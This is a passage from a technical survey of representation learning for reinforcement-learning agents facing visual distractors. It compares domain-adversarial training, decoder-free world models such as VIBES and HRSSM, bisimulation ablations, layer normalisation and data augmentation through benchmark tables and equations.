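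| Training method | Real data weighted 10% | Best weight for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Combined data only | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| With adversarial loss | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| With adversarial loss and domain label | 17.3 | 21.0 |

The last method hides the domain in most of the representation but also gives the policy an explicit domain label. Lei and colleagues argue that a policy needs to know whether it is in simulation or on a real robot, because the same movement can have different results. Their domains differ in physics as well as appearance, so the domain is relevant to the task. If only the wall changed, the label should be unnecessary. (The last row also uses an adjustment at test time that blends predictions made with and without the label.)

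Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used gradient reversal against a different shortcut. They trained robot models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. Many models learned to choose the task from the camera angle and ignore the written instruction. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to predict the task from the image features and used the reversed gradient to make the features less predictive. Removing this information from the features should do little harm, since the instruction also specifies the task.

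The table gives simulation results averaged over three seeds. In the swapped tests, each instruction came with the other task's camera angle. The "wrong task" column gives the share of swapped tests in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle.

| Model | Success, swapped angle | Wrong task | Success, usual angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
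| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The method also worked on a real robot moving a cup left or right. When both cup colour and background revealed the task in training, one model's success on swapped cues rose from 0% to 100%, though with only one trained seed. But the method is not fully reliable. For $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the three seeds still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the adversary's weight for each model partly by that model's success in swapped tests, which is impossible when the new background is unknown. They have no dependable way to choose the weight from training conditions alone.

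Other researchers avoid adversarial training. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) trains agents from videos recorded in another domain and uses the likelihood under a video prediction model as the reward. It cites unstable training and mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety, as reasons not to use a discriminator.

### Information the classifier misses

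If the classifier can only guess the background, it may just be too weak to detect it. Suppose the encoder represents a blue wall as 0 and a red wall as 1 or -1 with equal probability. The absolute value identifies the colour perfectly, but a logistic classifier without a hidden layer minimises its loss by predicting 50% every time. Its reversed gradient then doesn't push the encoder to change.

Ganin and Lempitsky's theory therefore requires a domain classifier that can detect any disagreement between two possible predictors. DARL's classifier may not meet this requirement, because it has one hidden layer of 100 units, while the actor and critic have hidden layers of 1,024 units. The actor and critic might therefore be able to use traces of the background that the classifier cannot detect.

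Li and colleagues' direct evidence that DARL's encoder removes the background is a set of two-dimensional maps of the vectors. SAC's vectors form separate clusters for different backgrounds, while DARL's overlap. But vectors that overlap in such maps can still contain information about the background. Lei and colleagues found that simulated and real images overlapped in similar maps, yet a small classifier could tell them apart with nearly 100% accuracy. A better test would be to freeze DARL's encoder and train a new, larger classifier to identify the background from its vectors.

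Gerigk and colleagues ran a test of this kind. During training, their classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, as did that of a second classifier that did not influence the encoder. But linear classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues explain that the encoder kept changing how it represented the task, much as $w$ and $u$ circle each other in the earlier example. The policy learned to rely on the instruction because the visual cue was unstable. The cue is stable again once training ends, so further training without the adversary could bring the shortcut back.

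## World models that do not reconstruct pixels

A world model uses recorded images, actions and rewards to learn how latent states and rewards evolve. Unlike a domain classifier, it doesn't need a label for every training background. The agent can then plan with the model or train its policy on experience the model generates. Dreamer, the best-known family of such agents, learns its latent states by training a decoder to reconstruct every image from them, including the background. Several newer models remove the decoder and use other signals to learn what the latent state should contain.

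### How Dreamer learns from images

Dreamer's latent state consists of a memory $h_t$, which summarises the past, and a random part $z_t$, which adds information from the current image $x_t$. Dreamer computes the memory from the previous state and action, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The encoder $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ infers $z_t$ from the memory and the image, while the dynamics model $p(z_t\mid h_t)$ predicts it from the memory alone. A decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and another network predicts the reward.

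Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the recorded images and rewards. This would require summing over every possible sequence of latent states. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, derives the usual substitute step by step. Sampling the latent states from the encoder turns the sum into an average, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

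$$\ln p(x,r\mid a)=\ln\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x,r,z\mid a)}{q(z\mid x,a)}\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{p(x,r,z\mid a)}{q(z\mid x,a)}\right].$$

Writing both distributions as products over time steps gives Dreamer's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\Big[\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The last term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes information in $z_t$ that the dynamics model did not predict. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). DreamerV3, the version used in most recent comparisons, does not penalize divergences below 1 nat. The actor and critic then learn from latent sequences, typically 15 steps long, which the dynamics model generates without any images.

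The image term is usually much larger than the other terms in the loss, since even a 64 by 64 pixel image has 12,288 colour values. Suppose the background covers 90% of the image and the best fixed guess for it is off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a Gaussian decoder of unit variance, this error adds about 55 nats per image to the loss. If the background comes from four clips of 60 frames each, identifying the current frame adds at most 5.5 nats, and later frames of the same clip add almost nothing because the model can predict them from its memory. Storing the background therefore lowers the loss substantially. Missing a target of 3 by 3 pixels adds only about 3.4 nats even if every value is off by 0.5, so a model with limited capacity may drop the target before the background.

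*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a coloured shape that jumps to a random position at every step, in front of random video frames. The position does not help predict anything, but small networks trained to read DreamerV3's latent state could recover it almost exactly. After 15 imagined steps, the latent state had lost much of its information about which shape was present, even though the agent's actions control the shape.

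### Matching latent states instead of images

Without a decoder, only the reward determines what the latent state contains. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* that this works poorly. Their model, HRSSM, replaces Dreamer's decoder with two losses.

The first loss uses masking. HRSSM divides a sequence of images into blocks of 10 by 10 pixels and four frames, and hides half of them at random. One encoder receives the masked sequence, while a slowly updated copy receives the full one. The loss is the squared difference between their latent states after scaling both to length 1, so the encoder has to infer what is behind the mask without redrawing it. The second loss is a bisimulation loss like SimSR's:

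$$\Big(d(z_i,z_j^m)-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,d(\hat z_{i+1},\hat z_{j+1}^m)\Big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, $m$ marks the masked version and the hats mark predictions of the world model. It shares SimSR's limited range.

Sun and colleagues argue that neither loss is enough alone. They prove that deleting noise variables leaves the optimal policy intact if those variables affect neither the reward nor the rest of the state and evolve independently of the remaining noise. But a random mask cannot single out such variables, and it may hide the walker's leg as easily as the scenery. The bisimulation loss, for its part, depends on a dynamics model that may be wrong. (The numerical example they give for this second point is faulty, because it uses cosine similarity where the loss uses cosine distance.)

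On DeepMind Control tasks with grey video backgrounds, HRSSM did better than most other methods, including DreamerV3 and DBC. It was slightly worse than DeepMDP on cartpole swing-up, perhaps because the masks sometimes hid the thin pole.

### An adversary that looks for missing information

Freed and colleagues avoid both masks and distances between states in their method, VIBES. They start from the same bound as Dreamer but let each image depend directly on earlier images as well as on the latent state. The true probability of the images then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancels, so the model needs no decoder. The remaining objective is

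$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\ln\frac{\hat p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_\psi(z_t\mid z_{<t},x_{<t},a_{<t})}+\ln\hat p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)\right].$$

The second term trains the latent state to predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next latent state. The numerator comes from the dynamics model, which receives the previous latent state and action and, in practice, a memory of earlier ones. The denominator comes from a second network, the adversary, which also receives all earlier images.

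Suppose the encoder records the walker's joint angles but not their velocities. The dynamics model then lacks the information to determine whether a leg is swinging forward or back, while the adversary can infer it from earlier frames. If the dynamics model's errors have four times the variance of the adversary's, the gap is $\tfrac12\ln4\approx0.69$ nats for each affected entry of the latent state, and the encoder can close it by also recording the velocities.

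The VIBES adversary and a domain classifier both train against the encoder, but they penalize opposite faults. A domain classifier penalizes unwanted information that remains in the latent state, so an encoder could avoid the penalty by always outputting the same vector. Keeping the whole scene would be enough to avoid the VIBES adversary's penalty, which is for missing useful information.

A constant encoder would also satisfy the VIBES adversary. As in DeepMDP, only the reward term prevents this, so VIBES probably shares the weakness that bisimulation losses have before an agent finds any reward.

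The adversary also penalises the encoder for storing only part of the background. If the latent state encodes the brightness of the current video frame but not which video is playing, the adversary can predict the next brightness better than the dynamics model can. The encoder can remove this penalty by storing more of the video or none of it, and the objective does not favour either option.

VIBES limits how much information the latent state can hold. The encoder outputs a unit-length mean vector with 50 entries, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry. If the mean vectors of two images differ by much less than the noise, their latent states are hard to tell apart.

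By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a vector can carry at most

$$\frac{50}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{50\times0.01^2}\right)\approx190\text{ bits.}$$

Identifying one of 240 video frames takes only 8 bits, so the limit alone is too loose to exclude a few background clips. The pressure to ignore the background is probably more gradual. All mean vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, so separating images by background leaves less distance between different poses, and the noise then harms reward predictions more.

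Training alternates between updating the adversary to predict better and updating the encoder, dynamics model and reward model on $\mathcal{L}$ with the adversary's weights frozen. Freed and colleagues prove that freezing these weights gives the correct gradient if the adversary is optimal and the objective is differentiable. To keep the adversary close to optimal, they train it at three times the encoder's learning rate. They also cap the fraction's contribution at zero whenever the adversary predicts worse than the dynamics model.

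### What the theorems guarantee

A history is everything the agent has seen and done so far. An encoder groups together all histories to which it gives the same distribution of latent states. Freed and colleagues prove that this grouping is a bisimulation relation if the latent state is sufficient, meaning that once the latent state and action are known, the history does not help predict the reward or the next latent state.

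Their main theorem states that every global maximum of $\mathcal{L}$ produces such a grouping, under these conditions:

- The adversary is optimal.
- Some combination of encoder and model within reach of the networks predicts both rewards and next latent states as well as the full history does.
- The training data cover all histories and actions.
- The distribution of latent states determines how probable each group of histories is. Gaussian encoders with fixed noise meet this condition.

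VIBES cannot meet the second condition in any useful task. It adds Gaussian noise to a mean vector, so every latent state is possible after every history, even if some states are very improbable. Exact sufficiency would then require the reward to have the same distribution after every history.

A further theorem covers this case. If the adversary is optimal and the rewards have finite entropy, then

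$$\mathcal{L}=C-\Delta-M,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the networks. $\Delta$ is the information about rewards and next latent states that is in the history but missing from the latent state. $M$ measures how far the dynamics and reward models are from the best possible predictions based on the latent state. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore reduces the missing information, provided the models are flexible enough. However, nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, and Freed and colleagues do not derive a limit on how much return an agent loses because of it.

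None of this requires the encoder to discard anything. Putting every history in its own group also gives a bisimulation relation, and an encoder that preserved the entire history would have $\Delta=0$. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the removal of distractors to the bottleneck. Their theory does not cover the bottleneck, so evidence for this effect has to come from experiments.

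### Scores with moving distractors

Their main test uses the easy dynamic setting of the Distracting Control Suite. The agents train for 500,000 steps with four background clips and are then tested on four new ones. The table gives mean returns out of 1,000. CoRe is a contrastive world model from 2021.

| Agent | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
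| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| SAC with random crops | 270 | 173 | 249 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES has the highest mean, and its lead over HRSSM is statistically significant ($p=0.02$). More than half of that lead comes from Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and Reacher is the only task on which the two differ significantly. On the walker, CoRe did significantly better than VIBES. DBC's mean of 68 is lower than SAC's score at the medium level, where SAC barely beat a blind agent.

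The two altered versions of VIBES help explain its lead over DreamerV3. With a reconstruction loss, the VIBES architecture scores 417, well above DreamerV3's 277. Replacing reconstruction with prediction of rewards and latent states raises the score to 606, and adding the adversary raises it by another 95 points. On the walker, though, reconstruction did at least as well as the full method.

Without the adversary, the objective penalises everything in the latent state that the dynamics model cannot predict. This discourages the encoder from recording random distractors, but also relevant events that happen at random, such as a traffic light changing. The adversary removes the penalty for events that no history could predict. Freed and colleagues suggest that it matters little when the simulator is deterministic and the images show the full state, because the adversary's term is then constant.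 DeepMind Control is deterministic, so they attribute the benefit there to moments when distractors or low resolution hide part of the robot.

They also suggest why Reacher is hard for other methods. The target's position changes between episodes, but the arm cannot move it, so a representation that focuses on what the agent controls may omit it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DreamerV3 also predicts rewards and still scored only 332. For DreamerV3, the target's small size in the image may matter more.

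The researchers looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 latent states to see what VIBES had learned on Reacher. The neighbours usually had different backgrounds but the same arrangement of arm and target. In some, the arm and target were rotated together, which changes neither the rewards nor the best actions. A bisimulation relation would also merge these rotated states.

VIBES also works without images. On a simulated snake robot with 100 links and 401 numerical inputs, it learned faster and reached higher returns than DreamerV3 and the reconstruction version, with four runs per method.

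### Static scenes and spare capacity

DreamerV3 did much better on Realistic ManiSkill, in which a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of real indoor scenes. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes throughout. Freed and colleagues trained every agent in the table except HRSSM, whose scores come from its own paper. The last column gives the share of a latent state's five nearest neighbours, taken from other episodes, that have the same background scene.

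| Agent | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet | Same scene (Lift Cube) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3-12M | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 40.9% |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 8.0% |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 | – |
| DreamerV3-1M | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | – |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 | – |

DreamerV3-12M had a higher mean than VIBES on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. It had about three times as many parameters and 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES.

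The comparison used 50 episodes per seed. If scenes are drawn evenly from the 88, only about 43% of frames share a scene with a frame from another episode, so DreamerV3-12M's share of 40.9% is close to the maximum possible. Its latent space is therefore organised by scene almost as strongly as the test can detect. The shares on Turn Faucet were similar, at 41.0% for DreamerV3-12M and 5.6% for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the scene would score about 1%, so VIBES retains some information about the scene.

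An agent can thus carry the background in its latent state and still do the task well. This is easy with a static scene, because identifying one of 88 scenes takes only 6.5 bits, which the memory can keep for the whole episode, whereas a video keeps changing, and in the Distracting Control Suite the camera and colours change too. The test scenes here also came from the same pool as the training scenes, so depending on familiar scenes does not hurt an encoder's test performance. Testing both agents in new rooms would show whether the difference between their latent spaces matters.

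DreamerV3-1M may score low because modelling the background uses capacity it needs for the task. But smaller models often do worse anyway, and Freed and colleagues did not train the two sizes on plain backgrounds for comparison. The parameter counts include the 1.9 million in VIBES's adversary, which the agent does not need after training. On Turn Faucet, the adversary seems to make learning more reliable, since two of the six runs without it failed.

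Sun and colleagues reported a score of 278 for HRSSM on Turn Faucet and 138 for an unofficial version of DreamerV3. In the results above, the official version scored 851, so HRSSM's advantage on this task may have come largely from a weak baseline.

### Planning without rewards

Some world models learn from recorded images and actions alone, so that an agent can later plan towards any goal shown in a picture. DINO-WM learns to predict the next features from DINOv2, a frozen image encoder pretrained on a large photo collection. To plan, it searches for actions that bring the predicted features close to those of the goal image. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Bisim* that a background that hardly changes is the easiest thing to predict, so a prediction loss does not push the model to discard it.

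JEPA-Bisim adds a small trainable encoder that compresses each of DINOv2's 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. It trains on the error in predicting the next compressed vector $w$, together with DBC's loss without the difference in rewards:

$$\Big(\lVert w-w'\rVert_2-\gamma\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert_2\Big)^2,$$

where $T$ is the dynamics model and the two transitions come from different recordings.

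Toso and colleagues argue that the similarity of their dynamics is enough to decide which states are equivalent. But without a reward term, all bisimulation distances are zero, as they are for a policy that never earns a reward, and a constant encoder fits them perfectly. Their bound on planning costs has the same problem. It assumes that the encoder reproduces these distances with an error no larger than the distances themselves, and if they are all zero, only a constant encoder can do that.

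To prevent this collapse, JEPA-Bisim adds a loss that forces the vectors to vary. The usual version of this loss requires a minimum amount of variation in every direction. In DINOv2 features, the direction with the most variation mostly reflects the background, so the usual version would preserve information the method is meant to remove. JEPA-Bisim therefore exempts that direction after a warm-up period. This exemption probably influences what the encoder keeps at least as much as the bisimulation loss does.

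The results are encouraging but come from small tests. In PointMaze, where a ball has to roll to a target, DINO-WM and JEPA-Bisim both succeeded about 80% of the time on the usual background. Across four background changes and one test with moving dots, DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its success rate, or 7.8% when its training included randomised backgrounds, while JEPA-Bisim gained 3.1%. With 50 trials per condition, the 3.1% gain is probably noise, but DINO-WM's largest loss, 40%, is not.

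On PushT, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. JEPA-Bisim started with a lower success rate than DINO-WM (36% against 48%), but under the changes its rate fell by 7.8% in relative terms, to an average of about 33%. DINO-WM's rate fell by 47.6%, to about 25%. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch for PointMaze instead of using DINOv2, the average drop in success rate rose to 29.4%, so the robustness depends heavily on the pretrained features.

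### Which backgrounds other training signals keep

Other recent models replace the decoder with a loss that relates the latent state to features of the image. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between entry $i$ of a projected latent state and entry $j$ of the encoded image, and minimise

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum makes matching entries agree, and the second keeps different entries from repeating information. The agent trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3 and did especially well when the objects that mattered were tiny.

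Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues later tested R2-Dreamer on six DeepMind Control tasks with video backgrounds. It led on most tasks when the videos played in order, but it was not robust when the frames came in random order. Their own model, StarWM, kept high returns on most tasks with random frames. StarWM still has a decoder, but an attention map determines which parts of the image enter the latent state, and the reconstruction error cannot alter this map. Instead, the map is trained so that the agent's action can be inferred from the selected parts, and with a contrastive loss that favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next.

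Neither signal involves rewards, so StarWM can fail to represent a target that the agent does not move. The table shows returns, averaged over three seeds, on Reacher and on a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup.

| Task and background | StarWM | StarWM with reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher, video in order | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in cup, random frames | 98 | 303 |
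| Ball in cup, video in order | 114 | 304 |

With random distractor frames, the Reacher target is the steadiest thing in the image apart from the arm, so the contrastive loss keeps it. A distractor video that plays in order is also steady, and the loss keeps the video instead of the target. The ball moves too much for the contrastive loss to favour it in either case. Training the attention map with reward prediction recovers much of the lost performance, which supports the suggestion that reward information is what helps VIBES on Reacher.

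Li found a contrastive loss more robust to distractors than pixel reconstruction or self-prediction. The loss trains Dreamer's latent state, combined with the actions that follow, to distinguish patches of the true future image from patches of other images. On three DeepMind Control tasks with colour videos in the background, this agent learned well, while Dreamer made little progress and an agent trained by self-prediction stayed near random performance. The result is surprising because a video whose frames play in order should help to identify the right future image. Li suggests that distractors do not consistently help to predict local patches. However, the experiments measure only returns, with three seeds per task, and do not test what the latent state contains.

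World models can also work without a decoder on ordinary images. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) has no decoder and matched Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game on which earlier decoder-free models had done worse. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports gains on navigation tasks that require memory. Neither result shows how well these models handle distractors.

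Most of these tests put the distractors behind the robot, where they look nothing like the objects in the task. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that resemble the target to a navigation task, PushT and a robot-arm task, at nine levels of difficulty. Its model trains on matched pairs of clean and cluttered images, which a simulator can easily produce. Without such pairs or a reward, a model would have little basis for telling the real target from the lookalike distractors.

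## Which parts of these methods produce the robustness

Most of the agents described so far change SAC in several ways at once, so a high score alone isn't enough to identify which change helped. That requires comparing otherwise similar agents trained with and without each change.

Luo and colleagues ran such a comparison for bisimulation methods. They tested DBC, MICo, RAP, SimSR and DBC-normed, which is DBC with Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's limit on the length of the vectors. They also tested plain SAC and DeepMDP, neither of which uses distances between states. DeepMDP adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC.

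The agents trained for about two million steps on 20 DeepMind Control tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images. In the numerical tasks, the distractors were 2 to 128 extra inputs filled with new random numbers at every step. The study covers 370 combinations of task and distractor across all types and levels of noise.

### The denoising factor

Returns measure how well an agent acts, which depends on much more than its encoder. Luo and colleagues therefore also measure the encoder directly. They take an image from the agent's experience and render the same task state with different noise. Pos is the average distance between the vectors of two such images, and Neg is the average distance between the vectors of two images drawn at random from the agent's experience. The denoising factor is

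$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}.$$

Suppose an encoder maps random pairs of walker images to vectors that are 1 apart on average, and images of the same pose in front of different walls to vectors that are 0.25 apart. The denoising factor is then $0.75/1.25=0.6$. It would be 0 if changing the wall moved the vector as far as switching to a random image, and 1 if changing the wall did not move the vector at all. Multiplying every vector by 10 leaves the score unchanged, so we can compare encoders that work on different scales.

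An encoder can score high without being useful. One that recorded only whether the walker was upright would score 1, but no agent could walk with so little information. The score also depends on the agent's behaviour. If a fallen walker lies still, randomly chosen images show nearly the same pose, so even a slight response to the background pulls the score towards 0. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against strict comparisons between agents that follow different policies.

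### Scores with images

The table shows the mean return over the 14 image-based tasks when agents trained and tested with the same distractors.

| Agent | Plain background | Grey video | Colour video | Random pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
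| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |

Even SAC kept 97% of its plain-background score with grey video and 96% with colour video, but only 74% with random pixel noise. This may be because an agent can become familiar with a few video clips but never sees the same noise twice.

Two pairs of agents in the table come close to isolating the effect of a distance loss. DBC and DeepMDP both predict rewards and next vectors, and differ mainly in DBC's bisimulation loss. Adding that loss lowered the mean score by 145 to 373 points. MICo, which adds a distance loss to SAC but no prediction losses, scored 29 to 55 points higher than SAC in all four settings. Since MICo already led by 32 points on the plain background, much of its advantage probably comes from better learning in general.

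RAP has the best mean in three of the four columns, but this is weak evidence for bisimulation distances. Luo and colleagues kept the settings from RAP's released code, which multiply the angle between two vectors by only $10^{-6}$ when computing their distance. They note that this "almost disables metric learning". RAP also uses half the learning rate of most of the other agents and vectors with 100 entries instead of 50, so its lead may come from these two differences.

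Much of that lead also comes from one task. On Reacher, RAP scored between 930 and 972 in all four settings, and no other agent exceeded 606. RAP led by more than 300 points even on the plain background, which has no distractors. Without Reacher, MICo would have the highest mean with grey video, and SimSR would have the highest with pixel noise.

Each image-based score averages only five seeds, too few for tasks where some runs fail completely. On a task where the agent moves a point to a target, SAC scored 327 with a plain background and 884 with grey video. The video is unlikely to have helped that much. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score is ±556, so a few failed runs probably account for the difference.

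### Normalising the vectors

With numerical inputs, SimSR did best on most tasks. Its encoder scales every vector to length 1, while most of the other numerical encoders had no normalisation. The image encoders of those other agents already ended in layer normalisation, which transforms each entry $z_i$ of a vector into

$$g_i\,\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b_i.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. Before $g_i$ and $b_i$ are applied, the vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (-1.22, 0, 1.22), so the output doesn't depend on the vector's overall size.

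Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation to the numerical encoders and repeated six tasks with 32 distractor inputs that had a standard deviation of 8. The table shows the scores without and with layer normalisation.

| Agent | Mean of six tasks | Walker, running |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 776 → 772 | 761 → 762 |
| DeepMDP | 364 → 790 | 348 → 776 |
| DBC-normed | 520 → 570 | 629 → 760 |
| SAC | 435 → 546 | 635 → 535 |
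| MICo | 411 → 516 | 456 → 611 |
| RAP | 399 → 491 | 649 → 662 |
| DBC | 226 → 312 | 24 → 343 |

DeepMDP rose from well below SimSR to about the same level without any distance loss. SimSR, which already normalised its vectors, gained nothing. This suggests that SimSR's success came from normalisation and self-prediction, which the two agents now share. In a further test, SimSR's scores dropped when its encoder no longer learned from self-prediction, which supports this explanation.

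Normalisation may help self-prediction so much because it stops the encoder from reducing the loss by shrinking all its vectors, which makes the prediction errors smaller without improving the predictions. With a fixed overall size, the encoder has to make the next vector more predictable. SAC, which makes no such predictions, gained much less from normalisation. With images, removing layer normalisation also caused a large drop in performance for every method.

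A harder version of the numerical tasks multiplies the combined vector of state and noise by a fixed random matrix. Every input is then a mixture of the two, so an encoder can no longer discard distractors by ignoring certain inputs. The state is still recoverable in principle because the matrix has an inverse. All agents got much worse as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation, but DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

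### Testing the distance loss alone

In a full agent, a better encoder leads to a better policy, which changes the data the encoder learns from. To break this loop, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent with layer normalisation collect all the data. They used the same data to train a second encoder, which never influenced the agent's actions, on one loss at a time and measured its denoising factor.

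The distance losses removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference, and the same was generally true of adding a distance loss. Layer normalisation greatly improved the encoders trained by self-prediction but only slightly improved those trained on distances. MICo's denoising factor stayed fairly low, as expected from its nonzero self-distances.

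This is strong evidence against the distance losses as currently implemented, but the distractors in this test favoured self-prediction. They were fresh random numbers, so an encoder that stores them makes its own next vector harder to predict. In video, however, each frame helps to predict the next, and self-prediction did badly with colour video in Li's world models. Self-prediction may therefore also need a training signal from the reward when the background is predictable.

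### One training image and many similar videos

The training set-up explains the poor results on unseen still images. Luo and colleagues drew a single video frame for each run and used it as the background in every copy of the simulator throughout training. The agent never saw the same pose in front of two backgrounds, so it could not learn from its data that the background was irrelevant. A bisimulation loss cannot fix this, because it compares only images that the agent has seen. DARL's agents trained with four images, so their data allowed comparisons between backgrounds.

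In the video runs, each copy of the simulator showed about 1,000 frames from four or five clips. SAC lost little when it moved to unseen grey clips, and Luo and colleagues question whether an agent needs a distance loss to do well on this popular test. SAC and DeepMDP also remained competitive across the other unseen backgrounds. But the training and test clips all came from the "driving car" category of Kinetics, so the unseen clips probably resembled the training clips. Colour made the test harder, perhaps because clips that look alike in grey can differ a lot in colour.

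Another reason for caution is that an agent that scored badly might have done better with its own tuning. Luo and colleagues mostly used published settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for image-based tasks with plain or grey video backgrounds, and applied them to the other distractors and to numerical inputs. They ran MICo with smaller networks than its original code and a different reward scale, and they ran DBC-normed without the curiosity reward and action prediction that its designers had added to prevent collapse. These changes do make the comparison of distances cleaner.

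### Reward and transition prediction

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion with a simpler agent. They added two losses to SAC, one for predicting the next vector and one for predicting the reward from that prediction. On six DeepMind Control tasks with natural video backgrounds, this agent did better than DBC. However, they took DBC's scores from its original paper, so differences in implementation could account for part of the gap.

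Tomar and colleagues then removed each loss in turn, with five runs per version. Without transition prediction, performance fell slightly on most tasks and more clearly on cartpole. Without reward prediction, the encoder collapsed towards giving every image the same vector. The critic still received rewards in that version, but they argue that its signal is very noisy early in training, when its value estimates are poor. Using the critic's estimates as the target for transition prediction also worked worse than using rewards.

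This seems to conflict with Luo's isolated test, in which self-prediction did well without any reward. The difference may arise because Luo's version predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which makes collapse less likely, and because the test used random numbers as distractors instead of video.

Reward prediction is of limited use when rewards are rare. In a task that involved catching a ball in a cup, Tomar and colleagues trained an agent to redraw only the robot on a black background. This was enough for robust performance, but the simulator had to supply the clean target images. An agent in the real world would have to work out which pixels to redraw.

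Contrastive learning lowered scores in their tests, where the agent had to pick out the next vector from among those of other images instead of predicting it. But in Li's world models, a contrastive loss was more robust than self-prediction. The two agents differ in almost everything else, so neither result shows which loss is better in general.

The benchmark can also change how methods rank. SPR, an agent that combines self-prediction with data augmentation, did best on a set of Atari games without distractors. But when Tomar and colleagues used its prediction loss on the DeepMind Control tasks with video, it brought little or no improvement over their simple agent.

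### Data augmentation

Augmentation trains an agent on altered copies of its images. The designer chooses the alterations in advance, assuming that they don't change what the agent should do. A designer who uses random crops assumes that shifting the image by a few pixels does not affect the best action. One who randomises colours assumes that colour is irrelevant, which would be dangerous for a car that has to obey traffic lights. Mirroring a CartPole image is wrong unless the action is mirrored too. The causal, bisimulation and domain-adversarial methods are meant to learn what is irrelevant from rewards or environment labels, rather than relying on the designer to specify it.

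Augmentation is effective and takes little compute when it changes only parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task. Tomar and colleagues attribute the success of crops against distractors to the robot always being in the middle of the image, so that a crop removes only background.

To test this, they moved the robot to one side or zoomed out. The table gives mean normalised scores on Cheetah Run and the walking task.

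| Augmentation | Standard view | Robot off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random flip | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The drop for crops, which they describe as drastic, is from 0.34 to 0.30, well within the reported variation of 0.14 and 0.08. Zooming out also makes the robot smaller, which could hurt any agent, and the score with flips fell as well. Crops also leave most of the background in place. DARL, for instance, cuts 84 by 84 pixels out of a 100 by 100 image, which keeps 71% of the picture. In Luo's walker images, the background covers 92.6% of the pixels, so much of it would remain after such a crop. Crops probably help for other reasons too, such as making it harder for the encoder to memorise exact pixel positions. Crops alone are not always enough, since DARL did better on new backgrounds than SAC with the same crops.

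### Foreground masks and pretrained encoders

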